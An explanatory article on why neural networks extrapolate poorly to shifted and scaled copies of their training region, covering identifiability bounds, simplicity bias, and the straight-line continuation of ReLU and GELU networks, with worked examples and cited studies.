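# How neural networks fail on translated and scaled copies of their training region

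## Training regions and their translated and scaled copies

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer tunes until the function reproduces a set of examples. The tuned network usually gives good answers for new inputs that lie among the examples. It often gives bad answers on the same task when every input is shifted by a fixed amount, or multiplied by a fixed factor, to where there were no examples. For instance, a network that has learned to return any number between −5 and 5 unchanged will typically return something other than 15 when given 15. Predicting outputs for inputs beyond the examples is called extrapolation. Shifted and multiplied copies of the training data are convenient for studying it because the experimenter knows exactly how the new inputs differ from the old ones and can work out the right answers.

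### Fitting a network to examples

Suppose the task is to predict a number y from a number x, given M example pairs. The simplest thing to fit is a straight line, y = wx + b, where w is a weight and b a bias. Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, starts from this case and builds a small network by bending many such lines and adding them up:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁x + b₁) + … + aₙσ(wₙx + bₙ)

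Each term is a unit, and σ is the activation function, a fixed nonlinear function. Without it, the sum would be a straight line. Two activation functions are common in work on extrapolation. ReLU(z) = max(0, z) keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(z) = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/(eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ), is an S-shaped curve whose values stay between −1 and 1.

A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, stacks layers of units so that each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026) notes, in its introduction to deep learning for particle physicists, that few current systems consist of an MLP alone. But MLPs are components of transformers, the design behind present language models, so how an MLP responds to inputs unlike those it was trained on matters beyond the small experiments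 that show it most clearly.

Fitting needs a loss function, which measures how wrong the network is. For numerical outputs, this is usually the squared difference between f(x) and y, averaged over the examples. The computer changes the parameters in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, insists on holding back part of the data as a test set, since a network could memorise the examples and score perfectly on them. But a test set chosen at random from the same data covers the same region of inputs as the training set, so a good test score is evidence about that region only.

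The training region, also called the support of the training distribution, is the part of input space from which the training examples come. With one input, it may be an interval such as [1, 2]. For colour images of 100 by 100 pixels, it lies in a space of 30,000 dimensions, because Hanada counts 30,000 input numbers per image. Some researchers instead use the convex hull of the training data, the smallest shape without gaps or dents that contains all of it. Webb, Dulberg and colleagues (2020) measure distance from this hull in *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation*. If the examples come from [1, 2] and [3, 4], then 2.5 is outside the support but inside the hull. For a single interval, the support and the hull are the same.

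### Shifting and stretching an interval

A translation shift adds a constant c to every input value, so x becomes x + c and the region moves without changing size. A scaling shift multiplies every input value by a constant k, so x becomes kx and the region grows or shrinks. The examples below apply a few shifts of each kind to the interval [1, 2].

| Change | Resulting copy | Part shared with [1, 2] |
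|---|---|---|
| Add 0.5 | [1.5, 2.5] | [1.5, 2] |
| Add 3 | [4, 5] | none |
| Multiply by 1.5 about 0 | [1.5, 3] | [1.5, 2] |
| Multiply by 3 about 0 | [3, 6] | none |
| Multiply by 3 about 1 | [1, 4] | all of it |
| Multiply by 3 about 1.5 | [0, 3] | all of it |

An interval translated by c does not overlap the original when c exceeds the interval's width. Every test input then lies outside the training interval, and increasing c further only moves the copy farther away.

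Unlike a translated copy, an enlarged copy can overlap the training interval however large the scale factor k is. This happens when the origin lies inside the interval, as it does for [−1, 1], because every enlarged copy then contains the whole original. If the interval lies to one side of the origin, the overlap ends once k is large enough, which for [1, 2] means k greater than 2. Overlap is easy to overlook when the inputs come in discrete steps. Webb and colleagues train on objects at levels 1 to 7 of size, brightness and position, and multiply these levels by 2 to 6 for their scaling tests. Doubling gives 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 14, and the levels 2, 4 and 6 were already in the training data.

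The last three rows of the table differ only in the point that stays fixed. Scaling about a point o sends x to o + k(x − o), which equals kx + (1 − k)o, so changing the origin adds a translation. The choice of units can determine the origin. Doubling a range of 10 to 20 degrees Celsius gives 20 to 40 degrees. In kelvin, the same range is about 283 to 293, and doubling it gives 566 to 586 kelvin, or roughly 293 to 313 degrees Celsius. A scaling factor therefore specifies the test inputs only if the origin is also given.

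### Extrapolation error

To put a number on the failure, let D be the training region, g the true function, f the fitted network and ℓ a loss function. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) then takes a probability distribution P over inputs outside D and defines the extrapolation error as

E_{x∼P}[ℓ(f(x), g(x))],

which is the average loss over inputs drawn from P. A network has no single extrapolation error, because the value depends on P. One and the same network can be nearly right just past the edge of the training region and useless ten widths away.

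*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same formula, with squared error as the loss and an average over whatever test distribution the experimenter picks. The formula allows that distribution to overlap the training region. This makes no difference for a translated copy far away, but for an enlarged copy it can make the extrapolation error look smaller than it is. If a network is trained on [−5, 5] and tested evenly over [−20, 20], an enlargement by four about zero, a quarter of the test points lie inside the training region. A network that is perfect there and wrong by the same amount everywhere else gets an average error a quarter lower than its true extrapolation error. This effect shrinks quickly as the number of inputs grows. With four inputs, the training region fills only 1/256 of a copy enlarged by four.

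### What the right answer does under the shift

The correct output on a translated or scaled copy of the training region depends on the task as well as on where the inputs moved, so the task determines which remedies can work.

In some tasks the correct output stays the same when the input shifts, f(x + c) = f(x), a property called invariance. Analogies of the form A:B::C:D have this property when the solver picks D from a list. If the terms are brightness levels, 2:4::5:7, the correct candidate is the one two levels above C. Adding 7 to every term and every candidate gives 9:11::12:14, and the correct candidate is still two levels above C and in the same place in the list. Multiplying the original levels by 3 gives 6:12::15:21, and the same candidate is again correct. Webb and colleagues built their benchmark on the fact that the correct choice stays the same under both changes. The invariance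 depends on the answer format, because a solver who had to state the level of D would have to answer 7 in the original problem and 14 in the translated one.

A task is equivariant when translating or scaling the input changes the answer by a matching, known amount. The survey *Geometric Algebra for Neural Networks* (2026) defines a function f as equivariant in general if transforming the input and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then transforming the output. Invariance is the special case in which the output transformation leaves the output unchanged.

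The simplest equivariant task is the identity function, f(x) = x, where adding ten to the input adds ten to the correct output. *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018) trained networks on this task with numbers from −5 to 5 and tested them on numbers from −20 to 20, averaging results over 100 networks per setting. The average error rose steeply on both sides of the training interval, and was worst for sharply curved activation functions such as tanh. The ReLU networks could have represented the identity exactly with two units, since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) for every x, but they did not learn to do so in training. Marcus, in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), also used the identity function to argue that MLPs generalise well within the space of their training examples and poorly outside it.

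Removing noise from an image is a more practical equivariant task. If a noisy row of pixels has the values 0.30, 0.34 and 0.29 and the clean row is 0.31 throughout, then brightening the noisy row by 0.20 should also brighten the clean row by 0.20, to 0.51. *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising* (Saied and Fleuret, 2026) gives this condition as f(ay + b**1**) = af(y) + b**1**, where f is the denoiser, y is the image, **1** is an image of ones, b changes the brightness and the positive number a changes the contrast. The condition covers both translation and scaling. Saied and Fleuret note that some classical methods satisfy both parts, while others, such as the widely used BM3D, satisfy only the scaling part.

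In other tasks, the answer follows a rule that the network has to continue outside the training region. For f(x) = x², moving the input by c changes the output by 2cx + c². This change depends on x as well as c, so no fixed adjustment of the output can account for it. Aguilar and colleagues trained an MLP on noisy values of x² from x = 1 to 2, where the outputs run from 1 to 4, and tested it from x = 2 to 10, where they run up to 100. They report that its average absolute error was 1.2 per cent of the average size of the true values inside the training interval and 85.1 per cent outside it. For comparison, a constant output of 4 would have an error of about 90 per cent on evenly spaced test points.

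In their sine example, an MLP with tanh units learned sin(x) on [−π, π] to within 0.3 per cent, but its error on [π, 3π] was 155.9 per cent. Always answering zero would have given an error of 100 per cent. The test interval is the training interval shifted by 2π, one full period, so the task is invariant under the shift. For example, the sine is 1 at both π/2 and 5π/2. The network still failed because nothing in the raw number 7.85 (5π/2) indicates that it is equivalent to 1.57 (π/2).

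The labels therefore depend on both the task and the transformation. Sine is invariant under a shift of 2π but not under a shift of 1. Squaring has no correction under translation that is the same for every input, but it does under scaling: multiplying the input by k multiplies the output by k², since (kx)² = k²x².

### Brightening an image and moving an object

A translation shift, as defined above, adds a constant to the input values, which for an image are the pixel intensities. With images, however, "translation" can also mean moving an object within the picture. Adding 0.2 to the row 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 gives 0.2, 0.2, 1.2, 0.2, 0.2, which is a brighter picture of the same scene. Moving the object one place to the right gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. This movement only rearranges the existing intensities, which is why *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (2026)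 describes it as a permutation of the pixel indices.

The moved image can still be outside the training region. If every training image had its object on the left, the pixels on the right were always dark, so the network has never seen a bright pixel there. Here too, whether the correct answer changes depends on the question. A handwritten digit keeps its name when it moves, but its centroid, the average position of its ink, moves with it. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) uses the centroid as a simple example of equivariance.

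When an experimenter describes images by a few underlying quantities, a translation in the space of those quantities may not be a translation in pixel space. The analogy images of Webb and colleagues each show a green square on a grey background, and one of the quantities is the square's horizontal position. Adding a constant to that position is a translation in the space of quantities, but the network receives only pixels, and the change rearranges their values. Even a shift in brightness doesn't add the same amount to every pixel, because the square gets brighter and the background stays the same.

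### Early reports

The failure is an old finding. Kramer and Leonard reported in 1990 and 1991 that MLPs behaved anomalously in a diagnosis application. Barnard and Wessels examined that case in *Extrapolation and interpolation in neural network classifiers* (1992) and blamed a mismatch between application and technique rather than a deficiency of the MLP. Haley and Soloway presented *Extrapolation limitations of multilayer feedforward neural networks* at a conference the same year. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* cites both 1992 papers as early reports that MLPs extrapolate badly. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (2022) also cites Barnard and Wessels for poor results on simple functions, which is a harsher summary than their own verdict on the MLP.

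These papers are old and their networks were tiny by present standards, but the behaviour persists in recent models. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (2026) gave 200 noiseless samples of a damped oscillation, a wave that dies away, to four models pretrained on large numbers of tables. Past the sampled range, all four models' predictions stopped oscillating and settled to a constant within about half a period, though two of them drifted towards zero, where the true signal also ends up.

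## Why training data leave the outside undetermined

Suppose a ReLU network has learned to return every number between −5 and 5 unchanged and also happens to return 15 when given 15. Adding one more unit, 3·ReLU(x − 5), does not change its predictions or loss on the training data, because the new unit outputs zero for every input up to 5. Given 15, however, the network now returns 45. Replacing the 3 with a suitable number would produce any other output at 15. All these networks fit every example from the training region equally well, so collecting more examples there would not help to choose between them.

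Aguilar and colleagues claim more generally that for any bounded training region, which they call a window, infinitely many functions agree to any chosen tolerance inside the window but differ by any amount outside it. Their contribution is to work out how well data from the window can distinguish two such functions that differ slightly inside it.

### Functions that agree inside the region

Two functions P₁ and P₂ are observationally equivalent on a window, to within ε, if

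√E[(P₁(x) − P₂(x))²] ≤ ε,

where the average E runs over the distribution of training inputs. The left side is the root-mean-square gap between the functions. The definition places no condition on their values outside the window.

The main example in the paper is sin(x) on [−π, π], paired with its degree-9 Taylor polynomial, which copies the value and first nine derivatives of the sine at zero:

T(x) = x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880

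| x | sin(x) | T(x) |
|---|---|---|
| π/2 | 1 | 1.000 |
| π | 0 | 0.007 |
| 3π/2 | −1 | −0.44 |
| 2π | 0 | 11.9 |
| 5π/2 | 1 | 124 |
| 3π | 0 | 796 |

The root-mean-square gap is 0.0016 on [−π, π], about 0.2 per cent of the typical size of the sine, and about 230 on [π, 3π].

### How often a test can pick the right function

Suppose someone knows that the data came from either P₁ or P₂ and has to guess which. Each training output is the true function's value plus independent, normally distributed noise. Proposition 1 of Aguilar and colleagues states that, for at least one of the two functions, the probability of guessing correctly is no higher than

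Φ(√n·ε/(2σ)).

In this bound, n is the number of examples, ε is the tolerance from the definition and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, so it equals one half at zero and approaches 1 as z grows. "At least one" is necessary because a person who always answers P₁ is right whenever P₁ is true. The bound covers every selection rule computed from data in the window, including training loss, held-out test score and cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to part of the data and scores it on the rest.

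The formula can be explained by treating the n outputs as a single point in n-dimensional space. Each candidate function predicts a centre for that point, and the two centres are typically at most √n·ε apart. Noise moves the point away from the true centre. The best test picks the nearer centre, so it errs when noise moves the point more than halfway towards the wrong one. The number inside Φ is half the distance between the centres, divided by σ.

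For 200 examples, noise of 0.5 and a gap of 0.071, the argument of Φ is 14.14 × 0.071/(2 × 0.5), or about 1.004, and Φ(1.004) is 0.842. Even the best possible test can therefore be wrong about one time in six. The bound on its accuracy drops to 0.62 with 20 examples and rises to 0.999 with 2,000.

If two functions differ at all inside the region, enough data can tell them apart, though the amount needed may be very large. For the sine and its polynomial, the proposition's bound on the success rate reaches 0.84 at about 390,000 examples when the noise is 0.5, but at only about 160 when the noise is 0.01. When ε is exactly zero, as with the extra ReLU unit, more data doesn't help, because the bound is one half for every n, the same as random guessing.

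### The sine network had no noise to blame

The MLP that learned the sine on [−π, π] and failed on [π, 3π] was trained on untransformed values of x and 128 noiseless outputs. Proposition 1 does not cover this case because it requires some noise, and as the noise shrinks to zero, the bound goes to 1 and rules nothing out. Anyone who knew the two formulas could have told them apart with one exact value near π. Aguilar and colleagues say that the functions are fully identifiable in this experiment.

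The network's parameters can produce an enormous range of functions, not just the sine and the polynomial, and many of these fit the 128 points about equally well. The network's remaining error of 0.3 per cent was already about as large as the gap between those two. Even a perfect fit would not have determined the output above π, because the loss has no term for any x there. That output depends on the network's architecture, its starting parameters and the path that training took.

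A second run supports this explanation. Aguilar and colleagues trained the same kind of network on values of the Taylor polynomial and scored both networks against both functions on [π, 3π].

| Training data | Error inside | Error outside, against sin(x) | Error outside, against T(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin(x) | 0.3% | 155.9% | 100.6% |
| T(x) | 0.6% | 154.3% | 100.5% |

The two networks had almost the same error outside the training region, and neither continued the function it had learned. A constant prediction of zero would also have an error of about 100 per cent against T(x), because the polynomial's values run into the hundreds. Recoding the inputs as sin(x) and cos(x) cut the MLP's outside error to 0.3 per cent without changing its inside error, so the network's size was not the obstacle.

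SINDy, a regression method that looks for a formula with few terms, failed in a different way. Aguilar and colleagues let it use powers of x up to the ninth. Inside the window, its error was 0.0 per cent whether it was trained on the Taylor polynomial or the sine. Outside the window, its error was still 0.0 per cent for the polynomial but exceeded 9,999 per cent for the sine. The assumption that the target is a short polynomial was correct only for the Taylor polynomial, and the quality of the fit did not distinguish the two cases.

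Adding noise does not automatically make the proposition relevant. In the x² experiment, Aguilar and colleagues used 150 examples with noise of 0.2 and compared x² with 4^(x−1). The two functions are equal at x = 1 and x = 2, stay close in between, and reach 100 and 262,144 at x = 10. Their gap inside the window is about 0.19, which makes the bound practically 1, yet the MLP failed badly outside the window. Aguilar and colleagues concede that their proposition is uninformative for both experiments. The proposition is mathematically sound, but the failures reported here are evidence of a more basic problem, which is that a flexible network can fit the inside in many ways and nothing in the loss favours the right one. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* used a noiseless damped oscillation for a related reason, so that any failure would reflect the model and not the data.

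Data from the window can help identify the right continuation when there are only a few candidates, but not reliably. Aguilar and colleagues fitted four models to 200 values of the sine on [−π, 0] with noise of 0.01. The models were a combination of sine and cosine, polynomials of degree 7 and 9, and a straight line. Cross-validation chose the sine-and-cosine model in 244 of 300 trials, the degree-7 polynomial in 37, the degree-9 polynomial in 19 and the line in none. This 81 per cent success rate is far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but it depended on a short list that already included the right answer. Even then, about one choice in five was a polynomial that fails badly farther out.

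### Adding a strip of data past the edge

Scoring the same four models on 100 points from [0, π], just past the edge of the training interval, identified the right one in all 300 trials. That strip was as wide as the training interval, so this result alone does not show that a narrow strip would be enough.

Aguilar and colleagues also derive a minimum width. Suppose two functions separate beyond the edge at a rate of at least r, so that at distance u past the edge they differ by at least ru. The average of (ru)² over a strip of width δ is r²δ²/3, which makes the root-mean-square gap in the strip at least rδ/√3. This is at least ε, the largest gap allowed inside the window, as soon as

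δ ≥ √3·ε/r.

The two functions differ enough within a strip of this width, but a finite number of noisy points may still be too few to detect the difference. If the strip holds m points with noise level σ and the functions differ there by d, the best test between two known functions succeeds with probability Φ(√m·d/(2σ)).

In practice, a modest strip was enough, but it had to be many times wider than the formula's minimum. For the sine experiment, Aguilar and colleagues estimated a minimum width of 0.017 and tried strips from 0.01 to π, again with noise of 0.01. A strip of width 0.02 picked the right model in 57 to 69 per cent of trials, worse than cross-validation without any strip. At 0.16, more than nine times the estimated minimum, the success rate was 77 per cent with 10 points and 90 per cent with 100. It reached 99 per cent at 0.64, a fifth of the width of the training interval.

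Strips cannot settle every case. The derivation assumes that the functions begin to separate at the edge. If the corner of the extra ReLU unit is moved to the far end of the strip, the original and altered networks agree throughout the strip too. A strip also only ranks the candidates on the list, so if all of them are wrong, the top-ranked one is merely the one that stays accurate farthest past the edge. The strip's points also need correct labels, so using a strip amounts to enlarging the training region a little.

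### Some assumptions are better than others

Training data do not determine how a function continues outside their region, so any extrapolation depends on an assumption. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) starts from the premise that inference outside the support of the data is meaningful only under suitable assumptions. Some assumptions are explicit, such as a formula that holds over the whole input space or a known causal mechanism. Others are built into the method. Ensembles of decision trees, for example, always extrapolate with a constant.

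Some assumptions are better than others, although the no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert and Schaffer published in the 1990s, are commonly read as suggesting otherwise. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorems with bowls of oatmeal. Three yes-or-no features, such as whether the oatmeal is hot, give eight kinds of bowl. For six of them, the learner knows whether they are tasty. The other two can be labelled in four ways. Any prediction for these two is completely right under one labelling, half right under two and completely wrong under one. If all four labellings are equally likely, every learning algorithm has an expected error of one half on the unseen bowls.

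Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the arithmetic but reject treating all labellings as equally likely, because this means that the known labels carry no information about the unknown ones, and so assumes from the outset that learning is impossible. They still agree that any procedure that turns data alone into predictions must have an inductive bias, a built-in preference among functions that fit the data. A method can then be justified relative to a chosen model. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) similarly argues that there are guarantees relative to a model, but no guarantee that a model is right in every situation.

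Aguilar and colleagues distinguish their result from these theorems. The no-free-lunch argument requires an unrestricted family of labellings, so it no longer holds under an assumption such as smoothness, which links each input to its neighbours. Their proposition requires only two functions, and both can be smooth, as the sine and its Taylor polynomial are. Data from outside the training region can distinguish those two functions, but they leave the average over all possible labellings of unseen inputs at one half.

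The contrast holds for smoothness, but it depends on what counts as a general assumption. Requiring the function to be periodic would rule out the polynomial, so Aguilar and colleagues would classify that requirement as a commitment to a particular process. By that standard, no general assumption could determine which candidate is correct.

A preference for simplicity is the most natural general assumption that might determine what a network does outside the training region. It works well for the network at the start of this section. If the loss includes a small penalty proportional to the sum of the squared parameters, the extra ReLU unit increases the penalty without improving the fit to the training data, so training would shrink that unit's parameters toward zero.

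Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) build a theory on this idea in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*. They assume that, of all the parameter settings that minimise the expected loss on the training region, the true one is the simplest by some chosen complexity measure. If it is simpler than all the others by a fixed margin, then minimising the loss plus a suitable complexity penalty finds it, and the excess loss outside the region shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. This guarantee does cover extrapolation, but it depends on the assumption that the true setting is the simplest.

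Ge and colleagues trained a small MLP on the identity function in three dimensions, using points clustered around four corners of a cube, (0,0,0), (0,0,1), (0,1,0) and (1,0,0). It reliably gave the right outputs around the other four. They also trained about a hundred comparison networks to give wrong outputs at those other corners. These networks had larger sums of squared parameters, as the theory predicts, but this is hardly surprising because they had to fit an additional and often irregular set of examples. The test was also easier than a translation or an enlargement, because each coordinate stayed near 0 or 1, values already covered in training, and only the combinations were new. That may explain why this MLP succeeded on the identity while the networks in *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* failed on it outside the range −5 to 5.

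There is broader evidence that a bias toward simplicity suits real data. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) reports that real datasets compress far better than the random labellings behind the no-free-lunch theorems. Neural networks are also biased toward low complexity, even randomly initialized language models. This helps explain why learning works at all, but *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) adds that the target must be simple in a sense similar to the one the learner is biased toward.

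Whether the sine is simpler than its Taylor polynomial depends on the terms used to write them. Written in sines and cosines, the sine is one term and the polynomial is complicated. Written in powers of x, the polynomial has five terms and the sine has infinitely many. SINDy's polynomial fits used five terms for both the sine data and the Taylor data, so counting terms would not have shown which fit was wrong. If a network is trained with a penalty on its parameters, a curve that flattens after π could easily incur a smaller penalty than one that keeps oscillating. Preferring simpler functions rules out arbitrary additions like the ReLU unit, but someone still has to choose how to measure simplicity, and that choice can determine how the function continues outside the training region.

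Training data that seem to contain no information about the outside can sometimes provide some under more specific assumptions. *Engression* (2023) assumes that the function g is monotone, meaning always rising or always falling, and that noise η is added to its input, so y = g(x + η). Suppose the training inputs stop at 2 and the noise reaches 0.5 in either direction. Some outputs recorded at x = 2 are then values of g at points up to 2.5. If the noise were ordinary measurement error, added to g(x), the same inputs would reveal nothing about g beyond 2.

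## Why ReLU networks continue in straight lines

The output of a ReLU network is made of straight pieces, and past the last bend it is a single straight line. Training on a curve such as x² improves the positions of the bends, but only where there are examples to fit. Beyond the edge of the training region, the output continues at roughly the slope it had there, while the target curves away from that line.

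### Building a curve from bends

A unit a·ReLU(wx + b) outputs zero on one side of its breakpoint, x = −b/w, and a straight line of slope aw on the other. A network with a single hidden layer of n units therefore has at most n breakpoints. Between neighbouring breakpoints the same units are active, so the network's slope is constant and equals the sum of their values of aw.

Three units are enough to join the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9) on the curve x²:

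f(x) = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2)

The slope is 1 between 0 and 1, 3 between 1 and 2, and 5 after that. Above x = 2 all three units are on, so f(x) = x + 2(x − 1) + 2(x − 2) = 5x − 6. No unit remains that could change the slope, and the formula holds however large x gets. The error against x² is

x² − (5x − 6) = (x − 2)(x − 3).

| x | x² | 5x − 6 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 6.5 | −0.25 |
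| 4 | 16 | 14 | 2 |
| 6 | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| 12 | 144 | 54 | 90 |

Between 2 and 3, the absolute error is at most 0.25. To the left of zero, all three units are off and the network outputs zero, which is also a straight line and is wrong by 9 at x = −3.

Extra layers do not change this, because weighted sums and ReLUs of piecewise linear functions are also piecewise linear. With several inputs, the breakpoints become flat boundaries that cut the input space into regions, and the network computes one linear formula in each region. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) points out that more layers cut the space near the data more finely but leave the outermost regions unbounded.

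### Where training puts the breakpoints

Rocha and colleagues trained networks with twelve hidden units on x² over [−3, 3], using 5, 10, 25 or 150 evenly spaced examples. They counted a breakpoint as used if the slope changed there by more than 0.05. The networks used 10, 10, 11 and 12 breakpoints respectively, while the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052. Most of this eightfold improvement came from putting the breakpoints in better places, since two extra breakpoints can explain only a little of it.

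A straight piece of width h that joins two points on a curve misses the curve by up to h²·max|f″|/8, where f″ is the second derivative. For x² this is h²/4, which gives the 0.25 in the example above. Wide pieces fit poorly where the target bends, so training lowers the loss by moving breakpoints there. A bend beyond the last example would not lower the loss this way. The movement is not always smooth. According to *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (2020), individual data points can attract or repel breakpoints.

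Some breakpoints still end up outside the training region. *Best free knot linear spline approximation and its application to neural networks* (2024) notes that optimisation decides where breakpoints go and may move some of them out of the interval. In an experiment on inputs from [−0.5, 0.5], *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024) found most of the breakpoints outside that interval when the learning rate, the size of the training steps, was large. A unit whose breakpoint is outside the region may output zero on all the training data, like the extra unit 3·ReLU(x − 5) in the previous section, or it may be on throughout the region and switch off farther out. In both cases the network can bend outside the region, where there are no training examples. So it is safer to say that the straight line begins after the last breakpoint than at the edge of the data.

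### The slope of the last piece

The architecture makes the last piece straight but does not determine its slope. Adding −5·ReLU(x − 3) to the three-unit network changes none of the four fitted values, but it keeps the output at 9 for every x above 3. Hong and Kratsios (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning*, prove that for any finite set of one-dimensional data there is a ReLU network that passes through every point and is constant beyond the first and the last. Their theorem gives no reason to think that ordinary training would find such a network.

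A better argument for 5x − 6 comes from *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021). It considers networks with one hidden layer and an added linear term that fit the data exactly with the smallest sum of squared weights, not counting the linear term and the biases. All of them continue along the line through the last two data points, because small weights correspond to a small total change of slope. The four points above force a total change of 4, from slope 1 to slope 5, and levelling off at x = 3 would add another 5. Hanin leaves open whether gradient descent with a very weak penalty on the weights reaches such a network, though he considers it plausible.

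Rocha and colleagues also trained networks with 64 hidden units on x² over [−3, 3] and tested them on [−6, 6]. The ReLU network fitted the curve almost exactly inside the training region but diverged from it immediately outside. They approximate its continuation by the tangent at x = 3, which is 6x − 9. The error is then (x − 3)², or 9 at x = 6 and 81 at x = 12.

That is only a modest improvement on the three-unit network, and it is close to the best a finer fit can do. If the last piece joins the points on the curve at x = 3 − h and x = 3, its error farther out is (x − 3)(x − 3 + h). As h shrinks from 1 towards 0, the error at x = 6 falls from 12 towards 9, but never below it. More units and more examples inside the region make h smaller, so they improve the fit there much more than they improve the continuation.

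### GELU networks grow on both sides

Many transformers use the activation function GELU(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ is the normal probability function from the previous section. It resembles a ReLU with a rounded corner, close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z. Rocha and colleagues found that a GELU network usually grows on both sides, even though a single GELU unit flattens on one.

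The reason is that the input weights can have either sign. A unit with a positive input weight contributes a sloping line far to the right and almost nothing far to the left, and a unit with a negative input weight does the reverse. The simplest case is

GELU(x) + GELU(−x) = x[Φ(x) − Φ(−x)],

which is 2.99 at both x = 3 and x = −3 and gets ever closer to |x| farther out. ReLU units combine in the same way, since ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|.

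In the GELU network trained on x², 34 of the 64 hidden units had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones. The network's slope approached 5.50 on the far right and −5.93 on the far left. It returned about 1,100 at x = 200 and about 1,180 at x = −200, while the correct answer at both points is 40,000. In 14 of 15 networks with widths from 4 to 128 units, the output grew on both sides. In the remaining network, all input weights were positive, so the output flattened on the left.

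On [−6, 6] the GELU network stayed closer to the parabola than the ReLU network did. Two lines sloping up on either side approximate a parabola tolerably well over a short distance, so a test that stopped at twice the training range would have made the GELU network look better at extrapolating than it is. Rocha and colleagues limit their claim of ever-growing error to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation layers, so it does not cover GELU inside a transformer with normalisation.

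### The neural tangent kernel

A finite ReLU network's output must eventually follow a straight line, but counting the network's pieces doesn't show how soon. The last breakpoint could lie a thousand times the training region's width beyond the data, and an infinitely wide network need not have a last breakpoint. Xu and colleagues address this in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* with a theorem about very wide networks. The theorem relies on the neural tangent kernel, which turns training such networks into a simpler problem.

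Let θ₀ be the network's random starting parameters and θ its parameters later in training. If the two are close, training has changed the output at x by about

φ(x)·(θ − θ₀),

where φ(x) is the list of derivatives of the output with respect to every parameter, taken at θ₀. In a very wide network, each parameter needs to move only slightly, because so many of them move together. With infinite width, suitably scaled starting parameters and infinitely small training steps, the approximation remains accurate for the whole of training. These conditions define the neural tangent kernel regime. The kernel itself is

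K(x, x′) = E[φ(x)·φ(x′)],

where the average E runs over the random starting parameters. It measures how strongly a training step that raises the output at x′ also raises the output at x. After training on examples x₁ to xₙ, the network computes

f(x) = c₁K(x, x₁) + … + cₙK(x, xₙ),

with coefficients chosen so that f fits the examples. This is equivalent to choosing, among all weightings of the features φ(x) that fit the data, the one with the smallest sum of squares. Anyone who wants to know how f behaves far from the data can now study the formula instead of following the training.

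### How soon the line straightens

Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues applies to a ReLU network with two layers of weights, hence one hidden layer, trained with squared loss in this regime. Choose any direction v from the origin, of length 1, and go out to the point tv. For any further step h > 0 in the same direction, the slope

[f(tv + hv) − f(tv)]/h

approaches a constant β_v as t grows, and its distance from that constant shrinks at the rate O(1/t). Going ten times farther out thus cuts the bound on the remaining deviation to a tenth. The constant β_v depends on the training data and on the direction, so the network can be straight along every ray from the origin and still have a different slope on each.

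The proof depends on which hidden units are on. A unit with weights w and bias b is on at tv when t(w·v) + b > 0, or equivalently when w·v + b/t > 0. As t grows, b/t approaches zero, so only the direction v matters, and the share of units that have yet to switch falls in proportion to 1/t. For example, with one input and standard normal weights and biases, the share of breakpoints (the inputs where units switch) farther than t from zero is (2/π)·arctan(1/t), which is half at t = 1, about 6 per cent at t = 10 and 0.6 per cent at t = 100. When hardly any units are left to switch, the output along the ray is almost linear.

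Training moved the breakpoints to useful places in the twelve-unit networks, but in the neural tangent kernel regime the parameters hardly move. The breakpoints therefore stay about where the random start put them, clustered around the origin, and training determines how much they contribute in total. The theorem covers networks with infinitely many pieces, which the finite-piece argument does not, and gives the rate at which they straighten. The line may still begin far from the training data, because the rate includes a factor that depends on the data and the direction and could be large.

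Xu and colleagues tested how closely ordinary finite networks follow straight lines outside the training region. They trained networks with two or four layers and widths of 64, 128 or 512 on quadratic, cosine, square-root and absolute-value functions of 1, 2 or 8 inputs. They also varied learning rates and batch sizes, which gave over 2,000 combinations of data and settings. For each trained network, they picked 5,000 random directions, took about 100 predictions along each, from the edge of the training region outwards, and fitted a straight line to them. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was above 0.99 in more than 96 per cent of cases. In their main text, they write that this is "always" so, which their appendix does not support.

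An R² of 0.99 also leaves room for some curvature. The predictions extended about ten times the training range beyond its edge, and over that distance a straight-line fit to the parabola x² would have an R² of roughly 0.95. The threshold therefore distinguishes the networks from the parabola they had learned, but a network could bend noticeably just past the edge and still meet it. The result is good evidence that networks of various depths and widths become nearly straight soon after the edge, but weaker evidence that they do so immediately. The networks generally failed to extrapolate the quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, as expected if their continuations are nearly straight.

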